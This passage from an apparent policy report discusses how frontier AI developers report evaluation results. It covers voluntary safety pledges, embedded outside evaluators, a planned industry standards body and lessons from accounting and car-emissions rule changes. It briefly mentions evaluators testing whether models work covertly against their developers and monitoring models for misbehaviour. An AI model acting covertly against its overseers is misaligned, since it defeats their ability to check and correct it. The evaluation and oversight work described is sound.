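A reader who sees three scores and three blanks has to decide what the blanks mean. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, readers can infer what is withheld. Suppose readers know the six scores in the example but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer is average, at 60. The developers with 90, 80 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. Readers then know that the other three average 40, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. The remaining two average 35, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

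That chain breaks if publishing has drawbacks for the developer. Suppose the staff time it takes and the material it gives critics are as bad for a developer as losing 12 points of reputation. The developer with 50 would end up with 38 if it published, but readers will assume it has 40 if it stays silent, so it doesn't publish. The developer with 70 still publishes, since 58 is better than 40. Three developers therefore publish scores and three don't, as in the original example. Readers who understand the situation can infer that the silent developers average about 40, but they can't tell the one with 50 from the one with 30.

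Readers can infer even less from a company's silence when it may have no result to publish. If publication depends on staffing, the three volunteers might be the developers with 90, 50 and 40. Their mean of 60 happens to be correct, but the silent group includes companies with 80 and 70, which readers would judge unfairly if they assumed the worst.

A developer's omission of a result is informative when readers know that the developer has the result, could easily publish it and has no good reason to withhold it. For example, a developer that ran a test knows how many attempts it allowed, so leaving that number out is suspicious. Developers do have a good reason to leave out the prompts that made a model most useful for building a weapon. Making early adoption the default, and requiring developers to publish their reasons for any departure, helps readers tell whether a developer didn't run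 a test or ran it and withheld the result.

### Promises made in Seoul and Washington

Frontier developers have made many voluntary commitments since 2023. These are the best available evidence of what companies do when nobody compels them, although not all were early adoption of a coming law.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on how they would evaluate and limit severe risks. Four more joined later. The policies were due by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, which leaves eight of the twenty without one. Some of the eight may no longer train models near the frontier, and some may have internal policies, so it is unclear why they haven't published.

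The twelve policies also differ in what they promise. METR counted how many contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release, accountability, a process for updates | 12 each |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
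| Full elicitation of a model's abilities | 7 |

The elements found in every policy are the easiest to promise in general terms. Only seven policies express an intention to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, and a low score means little if testers haven't done this. The count also doesn't measure quality, so a vague sentence counts the same as a detailed procedure. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, while Google DeepMind's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misaligned models. Both companies kept their promise to publish a policy, but a reader couldn't use the two policies to compare how the companies handle the same danger.

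The earlier White House commitments have a similar record. Sixteen companies signed them between July 2023 and July 2024, promising among other things to test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

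The eleven companies that scored zero may have protected their weights, since the researchers could count only public evidence and companies have reasons to keep security measures quiet. But outsiders gain little from a promise they can't check, and the researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

### Signing the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the rewarded setting. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says it gives providers less paperwork and more legal certainty than working out their own way to comply with the AI Act. The benefits were greatest in the first year, before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission said then that it would work with signatories that hadn't implemented every commitment immediately, rather than treat them as in breach.

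Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. Companies can sign only part of the Code, because it has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

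The reward evidently persuaded most of the large American developers to sign. It is less clear how much the reward changed their behaviour, since all six already had safety policies or wide experience of regulation, and companies that expect to comply anyway have the least to lose by signing. Meta's refusal shows that it preferred to argue its own case for compliance, not that its models were less safe. Readers would have to compare its reports with the signatories' to learn more.

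Partial signing works reasonably well here because the chapters cover different subjects. It would work badly if a company could pick individual commitments within the safety chapter, for instance by agreeing to publish test results but not the test conditions.

### How firm a voluntary pledge is

Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. METR counted Anthropic among the eight developers whose policies set conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and removed its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

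If one company pauses while its rivals continue, it alone bears the losses, and a rival may release the dangerous model anyway. The new policy kept a commitment to publish regular reports on risk, which is far less of a burden than a pause. One company's decision is weak evidence, but it suggests that companies facing competition are more likely to maintain voluntary reporting than voluntary restraint. A rule-maker who wants restraint will probably have to require it of everyone.

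Seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new voluntary commitment to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments agreed with President Trump.

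Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency, certification process, or technical standard for what an auditor must test. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the commitments add little to those the companies had already made. But the accord brings in Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had objected to new rules, and its text acknowledges that turning the commitments into law may later make sense.

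Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

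Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot involving four organisations. The arrangements vary a good deal:

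| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
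| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access," including to source code, training data and unreleased model versions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions Transluce's staff will work under.

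Critics compared these terms with the original pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

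*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of its publishing terms, under which it can't report what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

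These events support both sides of the argument over whether early adoption should be optional. Anthropic's offer led OpenAI to make the same promise, and outside evaluators were working in both companies within about nine weeks, probably faster than any legislature would have acted. But OpenAI could decide for itself what "employee-like" meant, and the two programmes differ more than a reader would assume from knowing only that both companies had embedded evaluators.

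New pledges keep appearing, each with different signatories. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits signatories to disclose their models' capabilities, allow some independent testing and follow common technical standards. Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, had signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Google and Meta had not, though both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. To find out what each company had promised by the end of 2026, a regulator would have to compare at least five documents.

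### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies may soon write their own common standard. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, should test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

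On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and that nobody had yet set out SAFA's enforcement powers. She says her outlet hadn't verified the report.

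The well-sourced accounts of SAFA, all from September, describe only a plan. They rely on unnamed people, except for OpenAI's confirmation of the joint work. Some less reliable sources have since described SAFA as formally launched. Rule-makers shouldn't refer to SAFA's standards in a law until the companies have announced the body and it has published some.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes more of the planned design, summarising The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

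A common definition of what the companies have already promised would be useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI interpreted "employee-like" so differently. But the people who write that definition would come largely from the companies that have to meet it. The list of possible scientific advisers included the head of METR, which evaluates both companies and might need SAFA's certification. Not everyone on the list had been approached, so this conflict of interest may never arise, but the overlap illustrates how few qualified people the field has.

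Membership is another difficulty. 李 reports that the group didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry. Cohere's chief executive had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, while agreeing that AI needs rules. Cohere then signed the Paris Call, which governments had helped to draw up. Cohere therefore seems to object to rules written by its largest competitors, a concern a regulator could address by controlling the drafting.

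### Adopters in substance and adopters in name

Accounting offers better evidence than AI on whether early adopters really change, because far more companies have adopted accounting standards early. Many companies switched to international accounting standards voluntarily before the EU and other jurisdictions made them compulsory. Supporters expected investors to reward those companies for being more open.

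In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail, Leuz and Verdi (2013) tested whether the benefit depended on how seriously a company took the switch. They looked for changes around the time of adoption in the company's incentives to report well, its actual reporting, and the outside scrutiny it faced. They classified companies with larger improvements as "serious" adopters and the others as "label" adopters, which had taken on the name of the standards without changing much else.

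On average, voluntary adoption often made little difference to how easily investors could trade a company's shares or to its cost of capital. But serious adopters' shares became easier to trade and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw no such gains. The pattern was similar when adoption was compulsory, so requiring a standard doesn't by itself make companies apply it seriously.

The study can't show that the standards caused the gains. A company that decides to become more open may adopt new standards, hire better accountants and talk more to analysts at the same time, and investors may be responding to all of these changes. Similarly, if AI developers that adopt a reporting standard early have fewer incidents, the standard may explain little of the difference.

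Investors also have money at stake and can read a company's accounts every quarter, whereas few readers of model reports have the incentive or expertise to punish an empty one. Label adoption may therefore be more tempting in AI. A regulator can look for it much as Daske and colleagues did, by comparing each developer's reports before and after it opts in. A developer that met 11 of the 23 STREAM criteria before adopting a standard and 12 afterwards has mostly adopted a label, while one that went from 11 to 18 has changed how it reports.

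Two accounting rules would be easy to apply to frontier AI standards. Under IFRS 16, a company that applied the standard early had to disclose that it had done so, so readers could see why its figures differed from its competitors'. The International Accounting Standards Board also requires companies to adopt some linked standards together. For instance, a company that adopted the 2011 standard on group accounts early had to apply the related standards on joint ventures and disclosures at the same time, so it couldn't adopt only the parts that made it look good.

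The equivalent for frontier developers would be to adopt all the report fields for all their current models, or none. Otherwise a company could give full details for a harmless model and keep the old format for the model that is best at hacking. A developer that switches to the new rule should also have to stay with it, so that it can't report selectively by returning to the old format after a bad result. Whoever drafts the reporting rules can decide how to label a report that meets only part of the standard.

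### Arguments for a default and for choice

The regulator gets more useful information, and gets it sooner, if early adoption is the default. Volunteers tend to be companies that already report well, so their experience reveals little about what will go wrong at the others. In the example of six developers, the regulator would learn most from the one with 30. If that developer opts out because it doesn't record how many attempts its models make, the regulator has found a problem that guidance can fix before the deadline.

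Making early adoption the default reduces selective reporting but doesn't end it. Defaults are powerful in pension schemes because many employees never get round to opting out. Inertia will matter much less for frontier developers, whose lawyers will consider the choice carefully. The pressure to adopt early comes from having to publish a reason for opting out, which journalists, customers and the regulator can question. If developers could opt out by citing "commercial considerations", the default would soon be no different from a free choice.

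Competition law provides a less obvious argument for having a public authority make early adoption the default. The Center for AI Safety describes a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Companies that agree to adopt a costly safety practice may face similar claims. If a public authority sets the default, each company can follow it without making an agreement with its rivals.

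The main argument for leaving early adoption optional is that some of the tests are unproven. Few people will object to developers having to state which version of a test they used. But if a regulator makes an unproven test the default, its scores gain official standing, and customers and reporters will use them before anyone knows how reliable they are. If METR's time horizon had been a default, developers and critics would have argued first about which of its very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was official.

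A default would also burden smaller developers more. Suppose filling in the standard fields takes 40 hours for each model and running a new cyber test takes 2,000. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, a company with 20 safety staff would spend about 0.1% of their time on the fields and 6% on the test. A company with three safety staff would spend 0.8% on the fields and 39% on the test. The smaller company could opt out, but its published reason would amount to an admission that it lacks the staff to test its model. Even if true, that would drive customers to its larger rivals.

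Developers who adopt early also help shape the rule. They find faults, suggest corrections and build software that others later have to use. This is often welcome because they know the most, but their corrections may favor their own models. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a harness built around one company's features can raise its model's score.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because large companies have the most influence when early adoption is optional and only a few of them do the early work. A default brings in more companies before the rule is final, including some that will complain if the rule doesn't suit them. The danger depends more on who controls the draft than on whether adoption is automatic, and a regulator can reduce it by publishing proposed changes and inviting comment from developers that opted out.

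### Default fields and optional tests

A rule-maker can make early adoption the default for some requirements and leave it optional for others. A default is easiest to justify where the developer already has the information, and choice where it would have to run an unproven test.

| Requirement | Setting before the effective date | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test version, model version, active safeguards, attempts and scoring | Default | The developer has this information from running the test |
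| Elicitation and harness | Default, with sensitive details going to an independent body | The developer has the information, but some of it could help attackers |
| Margin of error | Default | The developer can usually calculate it from existing results |
| Human baseline | Default to quote published scores; optional to collect new ones | New trials with human experts are slow and expensive |
| A new common test | Optional pilot | Nobody yet knows how well it works |
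| Embedded evaluators | Optional pilot, with the terms published | Companies and evaluators haven't settled on standard terms |

If early adoption is the default, a developer should give a separate reason for each field it leaves out. Security may be a good reason to withhold prompts, for example, but it doesn't explain omitting the number of attempts. Acceptable reasons might be that the developer never recorded the information, that an independent body holds it, or that producing it would require a new test, in which case the developer should estimate the cost. Every six months, the regulator could publish a count of the reasons given for each field, to show which fields most companies find difficult.

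An optional pilot has the same selection problem as optional reporting unless the regulator designs it carefully. Developers should sign up before they see any results and agree that the regulator will publish every result and any withdrawal. In the cyber example above, these terms would stop the published mean from moving to 48% or 68% once the developers had seen their scores.

Signing up in advance doesn't remove selection bias entirely, since a developer can guess how its model will do. The regulator can get a more varied group by paying for the pilot at small companies, or by having a government institute run the test for them. In the invented example, this help would spare the three-person safety team most of the 2,000 hours. It would also provide evidence on whether a company with few staff can run the test properly, which the large volunteers can't provide.

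Pilot tests should have no pass mark, and developers shouldn't advertise their results as official approval. Otherwise developers will train their models for the test while the regulator is still working out what the test measures. The regulator should also ask an outside team to repeat the test on at least some of the models. If two competent teams get very different scores from the same model, the test isn't ready to become a default, even if many developers have volunteered for it.

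## Writing reporting rules that keep developers comparable

When some developers adopt a reporting rule early and others wait, reports from the same year follow two sets of rules. This can prevent readers from comparing one developer's models over time, for instance to see whether its new model is better at hacking than its last one, or from comparing two developers at the same date.

If every developer switches to a new reporting rule on the same day, readers can still compare developers with each other, but they can't compare a developer's results from before and after the switch. If one developer keeps to the old rule for longer, readers can still follow its trend, but they can't compare it with rivals that have switched.

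Accountants have the same problem whenever a standard changes. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) includes comparability over time and between companies in its objective, and sets general rules for protecting it.

### Three ways to change an accounting rule

Under IAS 8, a company applying a new standard follows that standard's transition rules. If there are none, the company recalculates the earlier periods in its accounts as if it had always applied the new standard. This is called restatement, although IAS 8 itself uses that word only for correcting errors.

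A company is excused if restatement is "impracticable", meaning the company can't do it after making every reasonable effort. For example, it might be unable to work out the effect of the change or to separate what it knew at the time from what it learned later. It then restates as far back as it can and applies the new rule forward from there.

The IFRS Foundation let companies adopt IFRS 15, the revenue standard that took effect in January 2018, in one of two ways. They could restate each earlier period they presented, with shortcuts for some finished contracts, or leave the earlier years unchanged and record the whole accumulated difference as a single adjustment to retained earnings, the past profits kept in the business. AASB's *Appendix C -- Effective date and transition*, part of the Australian version of the standard, confirms that companies choosing the single adjustment could limit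 it to contracts that were still running.

A third method, which IAS 8 calls prospective application, is to apply the new rule only to events that occur after the rule changes.

Suppose a company opened in 2016. Under the old rule, its revenue was 100 in 2016, 110 in 2017 and 120 in 2018. Under the new rule, it would have been 90, 104 and 118.

| Method | 2017 revenue shown | 2018 revenue shown | Apparent growth |
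|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule throughout | 110 | 120 | 9.1% |
| Restatement | 104 | 118 | 13.5% |
| Cumulative adjustment | 110 | 118 | 7.3% |
| Forward only | 110 | 119 | 8.2% |

With a cumulative adjustment, the company also reduces its retained earnings by 16 at the start of 2018, ignoring tax and costs, because it recognised 210 over the first two years under the old rule and would have recognised 194 under the new one. In the forward-only row, the 2018 figure of 119 combines older contracts, which still follow the old rule, with new contracts, which follow the new one.

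The 7.3% growth figure compares revenue under two different rules, so it would be misleading on its own. IFRS 15 therefore required companies that chose the cumulative adjustment to explain how the new standard had changed each line of that year's accounts. Readers could then see that 2018 revenue would have been 120 under the old rule and calculate that growth would have been 9.1%.

In the IFRS Foundation's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 15*, many respondents commented on which method companies had used, and most of them said the cumulative adjustment was the most common, mainly because restatement cost more than it seemed worth. Most investors and other users of accounts said the transition went fairly smoothly and the extra disclosures helped. A few said they would always prefer full restatement because it gives the best information about trends. These opinions come from a consultation,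 so they don't establish how many companies used each method.

### The same choices for model reports

Restating a model report can take little work if the developer kept good records. A developer that logged all ten attempts at each hacking exercise can calculate a first-attempt score from that log. But if the new rule changes the exercises or the harness, the developer has to test the old model again.

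The time needed to test earlier models depends on how much of the work is setup, which is done only once. The invented cyber test from the discussion of early adoption took 2,000 hours. Suppose setup took 1,500 of those hours and running the test took 500 per model. Testing three earlier models would then take another 1,500 hours, about 4% of a year's work for a team of 20 and 29% for a team of three.

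A withdrawn model is harder to test. A developer that kept the weights can run the model again, but may no longer have the filters, instructions and tools that surrounded the model when customers used it. The new result would then describe the bare model, which may behave quite differently from the product. If the developer deleted the weights, nobody can repeat the test unless the developer had already published them.

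Testers also learn better elicitation methods over time, so a test in 2028 may bring out abilities in a 2026 model that nobody could have found at its release. That result helps measure how fast models have improved, but it would be unfair to judge the original release decision by it. Any restated result should therefore include both the date of the new test and the model's release date.

Test scores don't accumulate from year to year as profits do, so accounting's cumulative adjustment has no exact equivalent here. The closest substitute is for a developer to test one model under both the old and new rules and publish the difference. That difference describes only the model tested, so converting other models' scores requires statistical evidence from more than one model. Even for a single model, the effect of changing the ARC-AGI-3 harness depended heavily on the effort setting.

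| Method | Old model still in use | Withdrawn, weights kept | Withdrawn, weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Recalculate from logs, or test again | Possible, but the original safeguards and tools may be gone | Only if the logs contain enough detail |
| One model under both rules | One extra test | One extra test, with the same limits | Use a newer model |
| Forward only | No new testing | No new testing | No new testing |

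When a reporting rule changes, developers should generally restate any past results they can recalculate from their logs and test one current model under both the old and new rules. For everything else, the new rule should apply only to future results. Tables and charts should clearly mark the date of the change, and no chart should draw a continuous line across it.

### A transparency index that changed its questions

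The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how hard it becomes to compare scores over time when several things change at once. University researchers use it to score AI companies on how much they disclose, from their training data to their safety tests, with one point for each of 100 indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presents the index as a way to track whether the industry is becoming more or less transparent. It also includes a commitment to adjust the indicators as technology and policy change, which makes trends in transparency harder to track.

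| Edition | Average score | Companies | Indicators | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public material |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 41 | 13 | New 100 | Company reports for seven; researchers' search for six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) concludes that the progress made in 2024 has largely reversed. The average score returned almost to its 2023 level, but some of the fall may come from harder indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had warned that later editions might make the indicators harder to meet, because most companies already met many of them. If researchers replace ten indicators that a company meets with ten that it doesn't, its score falls by ten points even if it discloses as much as before. For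 example, the 2025 edition added an indicator on the overlap between a model's training data and its test questions, which no company disclosed adequately.

The earlier rise had a similar complication. In 2024, a new procedure let companies include previously unpublished information in their reports to the researchers, which prompted real disclosures on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025, several companies didn't submit a report, so they lost that opportunity.

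The results for individual companies are more informative. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The new questions could easily account for the smallest falls. They explain Meta's fall less convincingly, since Amazon and Google answered the same questions and lost little. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the researchers gathered its information themselves in 2025.

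The clearest evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from questions that stayed much the same. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score in 2025 was far above its 2023 score. A regulator can preserve such evidence by keeping a core of questions unchanged when it revises the rest. It could also score one year's disclosures against both the old and new indicators to separate the effect of the new questions from the change in what companies disclosed.

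### How carmakers could gain from a high starting value

The EU used dual reporting when it replaced its laboratory test for cars' carbon dioxide emissions. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) and was expected to give results closer to real driving (European Commission, 2017). According to Öko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*, new types of car had to take the WLTP from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2018.

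The law already limited each manufacturer's average emissions, as measured by the old test. Applying those limits directly to results from the new test would have changed how strict they were, so the law required "comparable stringency" under both. Öko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* describes how simulation software called CO2MPAS converted each car's WLTP result into an NEDC equivalent, which the authorities used to check compliance until 2020. Limits based on the WLTP replaced the old limits in 2021. Under European Commission rules, the authorities had recorded WLTP values for every newly registered car since January 2018.

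This protected the existing limits, but it created a loophole in the next ones. In 2017 the Commission proposed that manufacturers cut emissions by 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030 from their own 2021 WLTP results. A manufacturer with high WLTP results would have easier targets and could still meet its current limit using values based on the old test.

Suppose a manufacturer's cars really emitted 115 grams per kilometre on the WLTP. A 15% cut would bring them down to about 98 grams. If the manufacturer declared values 4.5% too high, its starting point would be about 120 grams and its target about 102 grams. It would then have to cut its real emissions by only about 11%.

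Commission scientists found signs that this was happening. *Documents reveal*, by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, describes tests in which manufacturers switched off the system that stops the engine when the car is stationary, changed gear in ways that burned more fuel, and started with depleted batteries that the engine had to recharge. Some also declared higher values than they had measured. Auto Express' *Car makers may already be manipulating new emissions tests*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the evidence came from 114 data sets and that declared values were 4.5% higher than measured ones. Carmakers denied any manipulation.

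Transport & Environment estimated that testing cars both ways would raise the starting point by about 10 grams and halve the effect of the proposed cuts. The estimate fits the example, where a starting point of 125 grams would leave a real cut of less than 8%. But Transport & Environment is a campaign group that was arguing for stricter rules, and it made the estimate before the Commission changed the procedure.

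In European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018), the EU tightened the procedure in several ways:

- Manufacturers had to report the emissions they measured for cars registered in 2020, as well as the values they declared.
- Equipment that affects emissions, if designed to work during the test, had to be running in both tests, and automatic cars had to use the same driving mode.
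- All results needed a correction for changes in the battery's charge.
- If the authorities couldn't confirm that an earlier test had met these conditions, the manufacturer had to repeat it under supervision. A missing battery correction alone needed only a recalculation.

If a manufacturer didn't send its measurements on time, the regulation generally had the Commission use the measurement from the version in each car family with the lowest energy demand. This would tend to lower the starting point and make the later target harder, so a manufacturer had little to gain by withholding data.

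*On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, by the clean transport research group ICCT, says these changes and later provisions aimed to close the loopholes. It still recommends more transparency, because the public data didn't distinguish measured values from declared ones.

AI developers could make any target that starts from their own measurements easier to meet by reporting a worse starting point. Suppose a law requires each developer to halve the rate at which users get past its model's safeguards. If the true rate is 8%, the target should be 4%. A developer that tests with some safeguards off might report 12% instead, and would then only have to reach 6%.

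The EU Code of Practice has a similar weak point, because a new model can qualify for lighter duties by scoring no higher than an older reference model. A developer could try harder to elicit capabilities from the reference model than from the new one. A regulator can reduce the risk by requiring the same elicitation for both models, keeping the logs, and having an outsider repeat some of the tests. Where the evidence supports a fixed threshold, it is safer than a percentage improvement because the developer gains nothing from a bad starting result.

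### Minimum rules for the transition

From the first day, every developer should publish the same core fields, including the test version and margin of error, whichever version of the rule it follows and even if it delays the new test.

Each report should also carry a label with the version of the rule it follows. Under IAS 8, a company can't describe its accounts as compliant unless they meet every requirement. A similar rule for model reports would allow two labels, such as "version 2, complete" and "version 2, partial". After the "partial" label, the developer would list each missing field and why it was omitted. If an independent body holds a sensitive field and vouches for it, the report could still count as complete, provided the label names that body.

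Developers should also disclose any transition relief they use. Companies that used one of IFRS 15's transition shortcuts had to apply it consistently to all their contracts, say that they had used it, and estimate its effect as far as they reasonably could. A developer that takes an exemption for old models should likewise apply it to all of them, so that it can't test only the ones likely to do well.

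When a reporting rule changes, some models need results under both the old and new versions during an overlap period. A developer that adopts the new version early should report both until the effective date, so readers can compare it with developers that haven't switched. Every other developer should report both for its first model after that date, so readers can follow its results over time. The overlap could end a year after the effective date. Double reporting should cover only a few important tests, because running everything twice would discourage companies from adopting the new version early.

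The exercises, harness, attempts, scoring and human baseline behind any single result all have to come from the same version of the test. This requirement would have ruled out the comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and human virologists. For an average across several tests, the rules should also fix the version of each test, or a developer could choose whichever version gave it the better score.

Developers should date and explain any change to a reported result. IAS 8 treats a change of rule, a new estimate and the correction of an error differently, and model reports should do the same. Suppose the developer whose model solved 31 of 50 exercises finds that the answers to two of those 31 had leaked into its training data. Removing both exercises corrects an error and changes the score to 29 out of 48, or 60%. If the developer instead retests the model with better prompts and gets 70%, that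 is a new measurement, and the original 62% is still correct for the earlier test. In both cases, the report should show the old figure beside the new one.

### Putting the fields in a shared format

These rules are much more useful if software can read the reports. Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built to gather published test results, already has a structure that could hold many of the fields. It files each score under a family of tests, a collection if there is one, a particular test, a part of that test, and a scoring method. For example, it files a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" as the accuracy score on one section of the MATH-500 test.

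The table shows how the system could hold a result from an invented cyber test.

| Information | Example entry | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|
| Test and scoring | Common cyber test, version 2; success on first attempt | The existing levels for test, part and scoring method |
| Settings | Temperature, answer length, harness and limits on the run | Existing fields for test settings |
| Tester | The developer | An existing field for developer, outsider or both |
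| Status of the old test | Version 1 superseded | An existing voluntary field |
| Reporting rule | Version 2, complete | A field the regulator should specify |
| Result under the old rule | Link to the version 1 result | A field the regulator should specify |
| Correction | Date, old figure, new figure and reason | A field the regulator should specify |

When two scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, the system can show which settings differed. A regulator could add a stricter check that warns readers whenever two results follow different versions of the rule, however close the scores are.

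The system can also show researchers the individual settings in a record and give policymakers a plain-language summary of the same record, with a warning if information is missing. A regulator could then keep the detail without expecting every reader to understand settings such as temperature.

Having a reporting format doesn't ensure that people will fill it in. Reuel and colleagues found that the field for whether a test is current or superseded was empty throughout their database. For the median test, only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for was available. They deliberately made their format permissive, so a regulator using it would have to make the necessary fields compulsory.

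The same model can also appear under different names in different sources, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and the system tries to match these automatically. Developers could avoid the guesswork by giving each released version a permanent identifier. Because contributors to the project can propose new fields, a regulator that relied on its format should keep a fixed copy, so that a change in the software doesn't change a legal duty.

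### Three developers and two versions of a test

Suppose a new rule takes effect on 1 January 2028. Under the old rule, developers run a cyber test of 200 exercises, with up to ten attempts at each. The new version has 400 harder exercises and allows one attempt at each. Both versions fix the harness and the other settings.

Developer A adopts the new rule a year early, in January 2027. Developer B switches on the effective date. Developer C has released nothing since 2026, so it has only an existing model to report, and the law gives it until 30 June 2028 to do so. Without labels or dual reporting, a reader in April 2028 would see this:

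| Developer and model | Report published | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | May 2026 | 70% |
| A2 | March 2027 | 52% |
| B1 | June 2027 | 78% |
| B2 | February 2028 | 61% |
| C1 | September 2026 | 74% |

Both A and B seem to have released models that are worse at hacking than their predecessors, and C's old model seems more capable than B's new one. None of these conclusions is justified. With the minimum rules, the reader would see much more:

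| Model | Old version | New version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
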